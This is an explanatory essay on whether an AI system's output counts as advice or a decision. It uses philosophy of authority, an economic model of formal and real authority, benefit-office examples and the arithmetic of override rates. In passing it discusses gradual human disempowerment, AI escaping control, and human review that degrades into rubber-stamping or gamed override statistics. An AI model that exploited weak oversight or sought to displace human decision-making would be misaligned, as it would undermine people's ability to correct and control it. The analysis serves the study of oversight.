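# Why the same AI output can count as advice or as a decision

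## One AI output used in two ways

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to assess loan applications, benefit claims and medical scans. The same output from the same system can advise a person, who then makes up their own mind, or it can settle the matter, with or without a person's signature. The difference matters to people who may want to appeal the outcome, to courts and regulators who have to work out who is responsible, and to researchers who fear that people are handing too much over to machines.

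Suppose two benefits offices run the same AI model on the same 10,000 applications and get the same recommendations to grant or refuse the benefit. In Office A, a caseworker reads each file and can reject the model's recommendation. In Office B, a caseworker clicks "approve" to put each recommendation into effect, whether it grants or refuses the benefit, and moves on to the next. Both offices may state in their staff handbooks that a human makes every decision, and both send letters with a human name at the bottom. Still, it seems natural to think that the caseworkers decide in Office A, and that the model decides, or comes close to deciding, in Office B.

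The example keeps the model, the applications and the recommendations the same in both offices, so only the staff's actions differ. No two real offices would handle identical files. How often Office A's caseworkers reject a recommendation matters a good deal, and the numbers come later.

Some agencies are setting up AI systems whose output could end up as either advice or a decision. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* describes a Google-run tool that Nevada's employment agency bought for appeals over unemployment benefits. After a state-employed referee holds a hearing, the tool goes through the evidence, checks it against state law and produces a ruling, which takes effect only if the referee signs it. Officials say the tool takes about five minutes a case, compared with ten minutes to several hours without it, and they expect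 the human check to add ten to thirty minutes. The agency's director, Christopher Sewell, insists on human review of everything. State senator Skip Daly expects the referees to grow comfortable with the tool, and Junggab Son, a computer scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, also thinks reviewers could trust it too much.

Sewell and Daly are talking about the same software, and nothing in the purchase settles which of them is right. The contract required state workers to judge the tool's ruling correct nine times out of ten. At that floor one ruling in ten is wrong by the workers' own lights, and a referee who signs everything lets all of those through. (In testing, the tool sometimes cited the wrong law or missed documents. Sewell said that his agency had fixed both faults.)

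According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that helps pick which claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, its staff should review. A spokesperson promised that a member of staff would always decide the cases the model helps to select. That promise covers the outcome of a review but leaves open who decides that a claimant must go through one. This matters if, as the Administrative Fairness Lab found, only 21 per cent of reviews turn up a payment error.

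### Outputs, runs and evidence

An output is whatever an AI system returns for a given input, such as a score, a recommendation, a text or a proposed action. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which interpret the European Union's AI Act, sort outputs into predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. Their example of a recommendation is a candidate to hire, whom people will then evaluate. If an organisation applies such recommendations automatically, "they become decisions". The same output can therefore belong to either category, depending on how it is used. Office B fits neither category well. The guidelines describe a decision as the product of a fully automated process with no human intervention, but in Office B a human intervenes by clicking, though the click changes nothing.

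The offices run the model but do not train it. The model is a large collection of numbers. During training, a computer goes through many past examples and gradually adjusts these numbers until the outputs come close to what the engineers want. Running the model, which specialists call inference, leaves the numbers unchanged. The computer combines them with one application in a long series of multiplications and additions, then returns a recommendation. Training happens once or every so often, but the model runs once for every application, so each office runs it 10,000 times. Because both offices use the same finished model, its training cannot explain the difference between them.

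Office B has delegated its decisions, in the sense that it lets an AI system settle matters its caseworkers would otherwise settle. This may have happened without anyone choosing it. The handbook may even forbid it, and the habit may have formed gradually when caseworkers were busy.

Suppose an inspector wants to find out which office is which. She could examine the chips, their power use, the jobs they ran, and the model's logged inputs and outputs, all of which would give her compute-side evidence. Or she could look at what people do with the outputs, which would give her human-side evidence. She might measure how long caseworkers spend on a file, count the recommendations they change, interview them, or ask how many caseworkers the office employs for its 10,000 files. She might also slip in a recommendation she knows is wrong and see whether anyone stops it. The label depends on what the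 evidence is about, wherever she finds it. A log of how long each file stayed open on a caseworker's screen is stored on a computer, but it counts as human-side evidence because it records what the caseworker did.

### Where the question comes from

The idea of using chips to find out who makes the decisions in an office makes sense only in the context of two lines of work that developed side by side. One is about the slow loss of human influence, and the other is about how states could check each other's use of AI.

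*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is the main statement of the worry about influence. Most accounts of catastrophe from AI involve a sudden event, such as a system escaping control, but this paper describes a route without one. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy. They also cannot run without human work, which gives rulers and firms a reason to keep people fed, educated and more or less content. If AI does the work more cheaply, that reason weakens, which also makes voting and buying somewhat less effective.

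Delegation drives the process. A firm that keeps strict human oversight while its rivals let AI choose suppliers and investments will probably fall behind, so firms hand over authority whether or not anyone thinks it wise. Governments face the same pressure from other governments. In the milder version of the outcome, which resembles Office B, politicians still officially make the decisions, but they turn to AI to advise them on which laws to pass, draft those laws, and even tell them what the current law is.

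Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the drift, for example by the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make. They also list possible limits: mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, and caps on how far AI may act alone in some fields. They do not expect these limits to achieve much by themselves. The more a limit costs a firm, the stronger the firm's incentive to get round it, and they think companies may delegate to AI regardless of what the law requires. Kulveit and colleagues think success depends on international coordination, because countries that hold back alone may fall behind those that do not. Both the measures and the limits require someone to tell decisions that AI made from decisions that it informed. They leave this as an open research question, framed as how to distinguish AI that extends human abilities from AI that displaces human influence.

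Not everyone accepts the larger story. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two such gradual scenarios, notes that these accounts assume uninterrupted technical progress in AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that formal authority could outlive effective influence, but it counts the result as permanent disempowerment only if people have also lost, for good, any realistic means of regaining that influence. Dependence on AI or temporary delegation is not enough. By that standard, Office B is not a case of permanent disempowerment as long as a manager can tell the caseworkers to start reading files again, though the manager must first notice that they have stopped.

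Others have raised this concern in particular fields. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that military leaders will conclude that faster and possibly cheaper AI systems should replace human operators, and that operations will then become too opaque for meaningful oversight. It argues that arms control must therefore explicitly protect human authority. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, examines the companies that build the most advanced models. These companies give a growing share of their own research to AI agents, which carry out steps themselves by calling tools. Decision-making has shifted least, and people still set the overall direction and make the consequential go/no-go decisions. The report recommends that companies publish a list of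 decisions reserved for people. It also warns that formal human authorisation may not guarantee a human decision, which is almost exactly the situation in Office B.

If governments wrote such limits into a treaty, each side would want to check the other. Proposals for checking AI agreements rely heavily on hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which sorts twenty hardware mechanisms by feasibility, explains that this is partly because inspectors can detect computing in a way they cannot detect algorithms or training data. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) examines three tasks for inspectors: finding the chips, checking that known chips are not being used for a large training run, and checking that a test of a model is authentic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026)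 proposes a way to fingerprint all the data that goes into or out of a computing cluster, and leaves regulators to decide which uses to allow.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) offers one of the fullest plans for checking compliance, with six largely independent layers. Three take readings from hardware, and the other three rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence work. The plan covers any rule that can be stated as a measurable property of AI models, code or data, including the inputs and outputs of a model in use. Such rules range from required safety tests to limits on military models. "A caseworker must decide each claim" looks like a different kind of rule, because it concerns what happens after the output has left the computer. Even the plan's interviews aim mainly to find out which models, data and code a company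 used. They would yield the kind of human-side evidence that the two offices call for only if the interviewer also asked what staff do with the outputs.

### The argument in three premises

Put the demand for limits on delegation next to the plans for checking chips, and a doubt arises about whether the second can serve the first. It can be set out as an argument:

1. Whether the AI decides depends on what people do with its output.
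2. A computing record depends only on the model, the input and the hardware.
3. The input does not depend on what people do with the output.

Therefore nobody can tell from the computing record who decides.

Under premise 1, the difference between the offices lies in the caseworkers' conduct. Premise 2 limits what can show up in the record. Premise 3 rules out the possibility that this conduct shapes what the caseworkers later enter into the model, since it would then show up in the record through the input.

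Let $m$ be the model, $x$ the input, $h$ the hardware and $u$ what people do with the output. Under premise 2, the record is a function of the first three, $r = g(m, x, h)$. Under premise 1, who decides depends on $u$. Under premise 3, $u$ can change while $x$ stays the same. The two offices have the same $m$, $x$ and $h$, so they have the same $r$, but they differ in $u$ and therefore in who decides. An inspector who has only $r$ must give the same verdict on both offices, so she will be wrong about one of them.

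The argument assumes the inspector has a complete and honest record of every chip, application and recommendation. No monitoring planned so far comes near that for a job of this size. Baker and colleagues aim to detect activity that occupies thousands of high-end chips for months, and processing 10,000 benefit applications would fall within the margin of error. But if the three premises hold, even better sensors will not help her tell the two offices apart, because both run the same computation. A treaty that limits delegation would therefore need inspectors who study people.

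If a premise fails even in some cases, chips and logs may be more useful. The following sections test each premise, starting with the claim that an output becomes a decision through what people do with it.

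## What makes something a decision rather than advice

The first premise is that whether the AI decides depends on what people do with its output. Whether this is true depends on what "decide" means. The word can mean selecting one option from several, or settling what will be done. A judge passing sentence does both. She picks a sentence from the range the law allows, and her choice settles the matter because the prison and the police act on it.

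The same output from a chess program can be a decision or advice. Given a position, the program searches possible continuations, scores the positions they lead to and returns the move with the best score. Suppose it returns a knight move. If the program is playing a match, the knight moves and the opponent has to respond. If a coach runs it on the same position during a lesson, the pupil may dislike the knight move and push a pawn instead. The program can run exactly the same search both times, but its selection settles which piece moves only in the match, because the organisers agreed to treat whatever it returns as its move.

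Premise 1 is true of settling but not of selecting. A complete computing record would show which option the model selected, so if only selecting mattered, the inspector from the two benefits offices could do her job with the record alone. We therefore need an argument about whether a limit on delegation should be concerned with settling. Writers on authority argued over much the same question long before computers.

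### Command, counsel and acceptance

Hobbes (1651) complains in *Of Counsell*, a chapter of *Leviathan*, that people confuse commands with counsel because both use the imperative, as in "Doe this." He distinguishes the two by who is speaking, to whom, and on what occasion. Someone who commands offers no reason beyond their own will, and Hobbes infers that they are after their own benefit. Someone who counsels argues from the benefit to the listener. In his biblical examples, "Sell all thou hast" is counsel because the person who sells will have treasure in heaven. The instruction to fetch an ass from the next village is a command because the disciples' only reason to go is that their master wants it.

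Hobbes says a person can be obliged to obey a command, for instance because they promised obedience, but cannot be obliged to follow counsel, since whoever ignores it bears the harm. If someone covenants to follow counsel, however, it becomes a command. This exception seems to fit Office B, where caseworkers approve everything. If a manager there has made the staff agree to follow every recommendation, the recommendations have become commands, even though they are still labelled "recommendations" on the screen. Hobbes also remarks that people with the right to command often soften an order by putting it in the "tune and phrase of Counsell", so he would not have relied on the label.

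His definitions don't apply very well to software. They depend on the speaker's will and on whose benefit the speaker claims to seek, but a model that sorts benefit applications has no obvious will and gains nothing from a refusal. We can still ask why the listener acts. Two caseworkers may refuse the same claimant for different reasons. In Office A, the caseworker refuses because the claimant earns too much. In Office B, she refuses because the screen showed "refuse", and she would have granted the application if it had shown "grant". Legal philosophers call this second kind of reason content-independent, because it would support any instruction, whatever it was.

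Hobbes writes that whoever asks for counsel "is Author of it" and so cannot punish the counsellor. By that standard, an office that asks a model for recommendations is responsible for them. But this is a point about blame, and an office can be answerable for 10,000 outcomes even if no one in it worked out any of them.

Chester Barnard, who ran the New Jersey Bell telephone company, went further in 1938 and argued that an order has authority only if the person who receives it accepts it. In his account, people accept an order when they understand it, believe that it fits the organisation's purpose, think it is compatible with their own interests and are able to carry it out. But each person also has what Barnard called a zone of indifference, a range of orders that they follow without consciously questioning them. The zone is wider the more the rewards of the job outweigh its burdens.

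The idea of a zone helps with Office B because even there, caseworkers probably wouldn't click through every recommendation. If the model recommended paying someone a million pounds a week, a caseworker would presumably stop. The zone in Office B covers nearly everything that looks like an ordinary recommendation, while the zone in Office A is narrow.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, apply Barnard's idea in the opposite direction, to AI agents that receive instructions. In current systems, they argue, safety training and the developer's standing instructions fix the zone, and the agent complies with any request that doesn't trigger a hard violation. They worry that when agents pass a task along a chain, each acts as an "unthinking router" and passes on any misunderstanding with it. They propose building agents that can recognise a doubtful request and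 challenge it or ask a person to check. An Office B caseworker is a human link of the same sort, and she would need the same ability to stop and question a request.

Critics of Barnard have complained that he leaves out power, since bosses can sometimes compel people. This is a fair complaint where software directs staff. Tomašev and colleagues describe ride-hailing and logistics systems that allocate and sequence tasks, set performance targets and enforce norms of behaviour. Suppose a driver loses work each time she turns down a trip. She does accept the trips, but the system's output has force because the firm penalises refusal. The people in Premise 1's phrase "what people do with its output" therefore have to include whoever decides what happens to staff who refuse.

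Herbert Simon, who borrowed a good deal from Barnard, gave the easiest test to apply. In his 1947 study of administration, he says a person accepts authority when they let someone else's decision guide what they do without examining its merits for themselves. Subordinates can have this kind of authority over their superiors too. If an executive leaves the choice of filing cabinets to a secretary and accepts the secretary's recommendation without reviewing it, Simon says, the executive has accepted the secretary's authority. The same thing happens in Office B, with a model in place of the secretary.

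The legal philosopher Joseph Raz distinguished advice from authoritative directives by their effect on the reasons a person already has. Ordinary advice adds to those reasons, and the person weighs them all together, while an authoritative directive is meant to replace some of them. His example is two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator, who considers the reasons on both sides and rules. If one of them then weighed the ruling alongside the original reasons, those reasons would count twice, because the ruling already takes them into account. If the two reopened the whole question, there would have been no point in going to an arbitrator.

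Simon describes how people behave, while Raz describes how a directive is supposed to work and, elsewhere in his theory, when people ought to let it work that way. The two accounts can lead to different conclusions. Office B's handbook may present the recommendation as one consideration among many, which is how Raz describes advice, while the caseworkers treat it in the way Simon describes. Simon's test matters more for determining who settles the claims.

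### Formal and real authority

Simon wrote in 1951 that a worker accepts a boss's authority when the boss's decision determines what the worker does, though usually only within an "area of acceptance". *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) starts from this definition and distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. For example, shareholders have limited control over their board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp projects that their divisions propose. The people with the right to decide can be several steps away from the people whose choices take effect.

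Their model has a principal, who could be a chief executive or a thesis adviser, and an agent, who is a human subordinate rather than an AI agent. The agent searches among at least three possible projects that look identical at first. Each project would bring the principal some profit and the agent some private benefit, such as an easier job or better career prospects. At least one would be bad enough for each of them that neither would want to pick at random. The principal has probability $E$ of learning what every project is worth, and otherwise learns nothing. The agent's probability is $e$. Both can raise their chances by working harder, but they dislike the extra effort.

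Suppose the principal has formal authority. If she is informed, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the agent proposes. If she is uninformed and the agent is informed, he proposes his favourite and she approves it, because she expects to gain something from it and would risk choosing worse by herself. If neither is informed, nothing happens. The agent therefore has real authority when two things are true together: the principal doesn't know, which has probability $1-E$, and he does, which has probability $e$. The model treats these as independent, so the probability is

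$$(1-E)\,e.$$

Let the caseworker be the principal and the AI model the agent, with $e = 0.95$ in both offices. "Informed" now means knowing the right outcome for an application. In Office A, caseworkers read the files, so put $E$ at 0.9. In Office B they hardly look, so put it at 0.05. The model then has real authority with probability $0.1 \times 0.95 = 0.095$ in Office A and $0.95 \times 0.95 = 0.9025$ in Office B. These are invented figures, but they show what the formula does with the 10,000 applications:

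| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker informed | 9,000 | 500 |
| Only the model informed | 950 | 9,025 |
| Neither informed | 50 | 475 |

So in both the careful office and the careless one, the model settles some cases and the caseworkers settle others. The formula gives a share of cases and doesn't identify a single decider. Premise 1 still holds in this form, because $e$ is the same in both offices and the difference comes entirely from $E$, which is a fact about the caseworkers.

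The first row of the table needs some care, because an informed caseworker who agrees with the model clicks "approve" just as an uninformed one would. Aghion and Tirole are slightly inconsistent about this case. One sentence in their description of their theoretical model, taken literally, counts every approval as rubber-stamping. But they say in their introduction that formal authority prevails whenever the principal is informed, even if she ends up with the agent's proposal, and their payoff formulas are consistent with this. The introduction's reading is better, because a caseworker who has checked a recommendation and found it correct has not given up any authority.

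The analogy breaks down in the last row. In the economic model, an agent who has learned nothing admits it and recommends doing nothing. An AI model that returns a recommendation for every application doesn't do that, and a benefits office can't leave 475 people without an answer. The caseworkers in Office B would approve those recommendations too, so the model's output would settle 9,500 applications, 475 of them with what amount to guesses.

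With human subordinates, we can't hold $e$ fixed while $E$ changes. In the paper, the agent works until the marginal cost of his effort equals $(1-E)b$, where $b$ is his benefit from getting his favourite project. The more often the boss is informed and overrides him, the less he gains from finding anything out, so $e$ falls as $E$ rises. For example, suppose the agent's marginal cost is $c\,e/(1-e)$ (a convenient form that the paper doesn't use) and $b/c = 20$. Then $e$ is 0.95 when $E$ is 0.05, but about 0.67 when $E$ is 0.9. The agent's chance of real authority under the careful boss is then 0.067, instead of the 0.095 it would be if $e$ stayed at 0.95.

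Human subordinates who expect to be overruled put in less work, so an inspector who reads their reports could perhaps tell from the quality whether the boss bothers to check them. A finished AI model does the same arithmetic on a given file whether a caseworker will study the result or ignore it, so its outputs contain no such clue.

The principal checks less as the agent improves, which should worry anyone who relies on human review. She checks until her marginal cost equals $(1-\alpha e)B$, where $B$ is her profit from the best project and $\alpha$ is the fraction of that profit she can expect from the agent's favourite. If $\alpha$ and $e$ are both 0.5, the gain from checking is $0.75B$. If both are 0.95, it is just under $0.1B$. So as the model gets better, even conscientious caseworkers have less reason to look. Nevada's referees could grow comfortable with their tool, as Senator Daly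 predicted, without any of them being lazy.

A heavier workload has a similar effect. Aghion and Tirole let one principal supervise $m$ identical subordinates, with a cost that depends on her total effort $mE$. If $e$ stays fixed, as it does for software, her best total effort stays fixed too, so $E$ is inversely proportional to $m$. If we treat each file as one subordinate's project, a caseworker who gets 18 times as many files goes from $E = 0.9$ to $E = 0.05$. That turns Office A into Office B without any change in the staff's attitude or in the handbook. In human organisations, Aghion and Tirole find that overload can help, because a boss who is too busy to interfere leaves subordinates to show more initiative. Software's $e$ is fixed, so overload reduces the caseworker's control without that benefit.

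Some arrangements fall between checking and not checking. A boss may know that she would have chosen differently and still let the subordinate's choice stand, to build a reputation for stepping in only when it matters. Aghion and Tirole explicitly distinguish this from rubber-stamping. A boss can also let the agent act first and keep the power to undo what he did. If reversing a payment costs an office £100 in staff time, the office will reverse a £500 mistake but leave a £60 one, even when someone has spotted both. The office won't use its right to reverse the small mistakes, but unlike in Office B, somebody has looked and made a choice.

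### Deferring for good reason

Deferring to an AI model can still be reasonable. Suppose the model is right on 95 per cent of applications, a caseworker working alone is right on 85 per cent, and their mistakes are independent. Out of 10,000 applications, they will disagree on 1,850, and the model will be right on 1,425 of those and the caseworker on 425. If she has no information that helps her tell these two groups apart, she should follow the model every time.

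Raz had an argument against giving the model's view extra weight without deferring to it completely. If she overrides the model at random in half of the disagreements, she gets 9,000 correct results, compared with 9,500 if she always defers. Any such compromise leaves her between her own record and the model's. Raz thought that an authority is normally legitimate when people would act better on the reasons that apply to them by following it than by trying to follow those reasons directly, unless deciding for oneself matters more than deciding correctly. He accepted that expert judgement can replace a person's own in much the same way as a directive does, so advice can function as a directive when the listener has good grounds for trusting the adviser.

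A caseworker who defers for these reasons does not make the decision herself, even though she can defend deferring. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an uninformed principal approves the agent's proposal because that is her best available move, but the agent still has real authority. Similarly, a patient may have good reason to let a surgeon choose the technique, but the surgeon still makes that choice.

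Suppose a caseworker approves a model's outputs without reading the files, but she checked its track record first and would go back to reading files if that record got worse. Her colleague approves just as quickly and has never wondered how good the model is. The model's output settles the result of any single file for both of them, and they would act differently only if the model deteriorated. She has given up control of the individual case but kept control of the practice of relying on the model, while her colleague has given up both. Who decides in that office therefore depends on whether the question is about the case or the practice.

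Most people who defer keep some ability to refuse. Raz distinguished clear mistakes from great ones with the example of adding up a long column of numbers. If exactly one of the numbers has a fraction in it and the total is a whole number, anyone can see at a glance that the total is wrong, even though the error may be tiny. A total that is wrong by several thousand may look normal until somebody does the sum again. A caseworker who stops only obviously absurd outputs will catch clear mistakes, large or small, but miss great ones that look ordinary, and in those cases the model's output settles the matter.

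The case for deference changes if she knows something extra. If she has noticed, for example, that the model handles self-employed claimants badly, she can overrule it on those claims and defer on the rest, and she may beat its 95 per cent. Such knowledge can come from past experience rather than long study of the file in front of her. Aghion and Tirole allow for a principal who is informed in this way, and a caseworker who has dealt with thousands of similar claims may need half a minute on a file that would take a new colleague an hour.

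Premise 1 also needs a small repair. Imagine that the model happens to be right on all 10,000 applications. The caseworkers in Office A read everything and reject nothing, and both offices send out identical letters. It would be odd to conclude that Office A's staff had stopped deciding because the model had a good year. They would have stopped a wrong recommendation, and the staff of Office B would have let it through. "What people do with its output" has to include what they would have done with a different one. This makes the inspector's work harder, since nothing that actually happened need reveal it, and it explains why she might want to plant a wrong recommendation. (How well any measure of deference picks up this difference is a separate matter.)

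### The rule "always follow the output"

Suppose that on Monday a caseworker adopts a rule of always following the AI's output, and by Friday she has approved 500 recommendations under it. She may have decided each of the 500 cases, or she may have decided only to adopt the rule.

She could have dropped the rule at any click, but this doesn't show that she made 500 separate decisions to keep it. By Wednesday, it may no longer occur to her to reconsider. Her freedom to drop the rule does show that she still holds formal authority over each case, but real authority over most of them went to the model on Monday.

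Someone who adopts a rule of following a model's output on every application might argue that she decided only the rule, not the individual cases. That argument depends on what she could foresee. If the rule were to refuse anyone with savings above £20,000, she could work out its effect on any given applicant, so adopting it would come very close to deciding the cases. With a trained model, she may know from past figures that it will refuse about three in ten applicants, but she can't tell which ones without running it. She has chosen what will produce the results, and roughly how many refusals there will be, without choosing any individual result. If she had run the model on all the applications and read the results before adopting the rule, she would have decided the cases too, because she would have known the results when she agreed to them.

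Aghion and Tirole also work out what happens when the principal hands over formal authority and can no longer overrule the agent. The agent's choice then takes effect whenever he is informed, with probability $e$ instead of $(1-E)e$. The difference is $E\,e$, the probability that both are informed. That is 475 applications in Office B, where caseworkers seldom know enough to overrule the model, and 8,550 in Office A, where they usually do. A binding rule in Office A would raise the number of applications the model settles from 950 to 9,500, and the caseworkers would go on reading files to no effect.

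A caseworker's private resolution to follow the model's output is not binding in Hobbes's sense. For Hobbes, counsel became a command when a person covenanted to follow it, and a covenant needs another party who can hold her to it. If her manager imposed the rule and disciplines anyone who departs from it, she has lost even the formal authority to decide, and the manager is the one who decided that the model should settle the claims. He may have done so years earlier and since changed jobs, so an inspector who interviewed only the caseworkers would learn that they follow the output but might never find out who made that choice.

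It also matters whether an organisation can still stop following the model's output in practice, whoever made the rule to follow it. An organisation may keep the right to repeal that rule after it has lost the ability to work without the model. For example, an office that has kept only enough staff to click through the model's outputs can repeal the rule, but it will then have nobody to read its 10,000 files. Courts have had to deal with versions of this problem, in which an organisation treats a score produced elsewhere as final.

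### Whether software can decide at all

Many philosophers of action would deny that an AI model can decide anything, though the discussion so far has allowed that it might. On a common view, deciding means forming an intention, usually after some deliberation about what to do, and software has no intentions. If that is correct, no model decides anything in either office, and premise 1 is false as it stands, because nothing people do with an output could make the model a decider.

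The view has an awkward consequence in Office B. The caseworker intended to click, but she never deliberated about the claimant. If deciding a claim takes deliberation about that claim, nobody decided this one, even though the claimant lost their benefit. A defender of the view can accept this, and perhaps should, because large organisations do some things that nobody decided, and that is a serious complaint about them.

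The argument about the two offices doesn't need the word anyway. When two football captains toss a coin for kick-off, the coin intends nothing, but the way it lands settles who kicks off because the captains agreed to abide by it. Premise 1 can therefore say that whether the AI's output *settles the matter* depends on what people do with it. The offices still differ just as much, and the inspector has the same trouble telling them apart. The worries that make people want to tell them apart don't depend on machines having minds either. The loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe would be the same even if the systems that took over the work intended nothing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly warns that psychological descriptions of AI systems can obscure what causes what.

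Deliberation may be necessary for deciding, but it can't be what separates a decision from advice, because good advisers deliberate too. A minister's adviser may deliberate for weeks before the minister ignores her. Some AI models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and someone who holds the intention view could count this as deliberation and conclude that those models do decide. But a model could produce the same chain of reasoning for Office A as for Office B.

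The opposite view is that selecting an option is enough to count as deciding. An engine that picks the knight move has decided on it, whatever the pupil does next. Ordinary speech allows this use of "decide". If the view is right, the AI decides in both offices, the computing record shows that it does, and the argument from the three premises fails at its first step.

If selecting an option counts as deciding, advice is no longer distinct from a decision. When a junior official recommends refusing an application and her superior grants it, the same application has, on this definition, received two contradictory decisions. The official did decide what to recommend, but a claimant who wants to know whether she will be paid has no interest in that decision. The definition would be equally unhelpful in a treaty, which would forbid a government to ask an AI system for a recommendation as well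 as to obey one.

Still, the selecting view has a point when people see only what the system has selected. If a model like the one on trial for Universal Credit picks 100 of 10,000 claims for review, staff decide those 100, but the model has in effect settled that nobody will look at the other 9,900. That is because staff don't open the other files. If they read a random sample of them every week, the same selection would settle less.

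Selecting an action is hardest to separate from settling it in the case of AI agents. An agent that selects "pay this invoice" and calls a payment tool has moved the money before anyone could treat its output as advice. But the call moves money only because somebody connected the agent to a live account. If an engineer connects it to a test copy of the payment system instead, the agent can select the same call with the same details and no supplier gets paid. An arrangement that people made still settles the payment. Here, that arrangement is a set of permissions and connections inside a computer system, which an inspector with the right records could examine.

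## Rubber-stamping and what override rates can show

Rubber-stamping an output means approving it without forming a judgement that could have led to refusal. As with the two offices in a year when the model made no mistakes, the test is whether the person would have stopped a wrong output, so someone who agrees every time can still pass.

Most reviewers would stop some wrong outputs and miss others. A pharmacist who checks a doctor's prescriptions would catch a tenfold overdose but might miss a drug that reacts badly with something the patient bought elsewhere. So the answer to the counterfactual question is usually a detection rate, the proportion of wrong outputs that the reviewer stops. This rate depends on the kind of mistake as well as on the reviewer.

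An inspector needs to know how often a caseworker rejects correct recommendations as well as wrong ones, because a high detection rate alone doesn't prove judgement. A caseworker who rejects everything stops all the wrong recommendations, and one who tosses a coin over each file stops about half of them, but neither has considered the claims. A caseworker who judges the files with any success rejects wrong recommendations more often than correct ones.

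### The arithmetic of an override rate

Organisations rarely know either figure, but their software can easily count the override rate, the share of AI outputs that the reviewer changes or rejects.

Suppose a model returns $N$ outputs and a share $e$ of them are wrong. (In Aghion and Tirole's model, $e$ was the probability that the agent was informed. Here it is the AI's error rate, so a better model has a lower $e$.) If the reviewer stops a share $d$ of the wrong outputs, she overrides $edN$ of them. If she also overrides a share $f$ of the correct outputs, that adds $(1-e)fN$. Dividing the total by $N$ gives the override rate:

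$$r = e\,d + (1-e)\,f.$$

An agency that publishes only $r$ has given one number that depends on three unknowns, so very different offices can report the same one.

Suppose the model is wrong on 200 of each benefits office's 10,000 applications, so $e = 0.02$. Office A's caseworkers read the files. They stop 190 of the wrong recommendations and mistakenly change 10 correct ones. Office B's caseworkers used to approve everything, but their manager told them to reject 2 per cent after hearing that inspectors get suspicious when nobody disagrees with the computer. They pick the files at random, so about 4 of their 200 rejections are of wrong recommendations and 196 are of correct ones.

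| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs stopped | 190 of 200 | 4 of 200 |
| Correct outputs overridden | 10 of 9,800 | 196 of 9,800 |
| Override rate $r$ | 2% | 2% |
| Detection rate $d$ | 95% | 2% |
| Correct outputs overridden, as a share $f$ | 0.1% | 2% |
| Wrong results after review | 20 | 392 |

Both offices can report that their staff overruled the model in 2 per cent of cases. In Office B, $d$ and $f$ are equal, as they are on average when people reject files without regard to merit. The review there also does harm, because 392 claimants receive the wrong result after the random rejections, compared with 200 if the caseworkers had kept approving everything.

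The model's accuracy can't distinguish the two offices, because both use the same model. With $r$ and $e$ both at 0.02, the detection rate could be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent without $f$ having to rise much above 2 per cent.

The error rate does help when it is higher than the override rate. A reviewer can't have stopped more wrong outputs than she overrode, so $d$ is at most $r/e$. Nevada's contract for its unemployment appeals tool allowed one ruling in ten to be wrong. If the tool only just met that standard and the referees changed one ruling in a hundred, they would be stopping at most a tenth of the wrong rulings. A low override rate is therefore good evidence of rubber-stamping only when somebody has shown that the AI often errs. When the override rate is higher than the error rate, the reviewer must be changing some correct outputs. For example, a reviewer who overrides 30 per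 cent of the outputs of a model that is wrong on 10 per cent must be changing at least 22 per cent of the correct ones.

Trends in the override rate are just as hard to interpret. If a new version of the model is wrong on only 20 applications instead of 200, and Office A's staff work exactly as before, their override rate falls from 2 per cent to about 0.3 per cent. It would fall by the same amount if the model did not change and the staff's detection rate dropped from 95 per cent to 10 per cent.

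An auditor can learn more if she knows from some other source that the error rate has changed. Let it go from $e_1$ to $e_2$ while $d$ and $f$ stay the same. Subtracting one override rate from the other gives

$$r_2 - r_1 = (e_2 - e_1)(d - f).$$

Suppose a faulty update makes the model wrong on 1,000 of the 10,000 applications. Office A's override rate rises to about 9.6 per cent, while Office B's stays at 2 per cent. The override rate follows the error rate only if the reviewers can tell wrong outputs from correct ones. The weak point is the assumption that $d$ and $f$ stay the same, since people who start to see a lot of errors probably read more carefully. (An inspector can also raise the error rate on purpose, by planting wrong outputs.)

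The formula assumes that each output is either right or wrong and that an override reverses it. That suits a choice between granting and refusing, but not a drafted ruling like the ones in Nevada. Correcting a date and reversing the outcome both change a draft, so an agency that counted both as overrides could report a high override rate even if its referees never questioned a result.

### Developers approving commands

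Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published an override rate and a detection rate for people using Claude Code, an AI agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In its manual setting, a permission prompt appears before a command runs, and the user approves or refuses. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), users approve 97 per cent of these prompts. The company was explaining why it would replace most of the prompts with its own automated check, so it had a reason to show human approval in a bad light, but its data on what people did are still useful.

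Anthropic suggests that many users approve commands by reflex, though it grants that most of the commands are probably safe and routine. The meaning of a 3 per cent refusal rate depends on how many are dangerous. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would refuse 0.1 per cent, so users are refusing thirty times as many as they need to. If one in ten is dangerous, users are stopping at most 30 per cent of the dangerous ones.

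The figure is very different when Claude, in the same product, presents a plan for a task and the user has to accept it. Users reject 39 per cent of plans. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely, which is probably part of the explanation, since prompts can arrive dozens or hundreds of times a day. But a user may also reject a good plan because she would rather do the job another way. The 39 per cent includes both caught mistakes and differences of preference, so it isn't a detection rate either.

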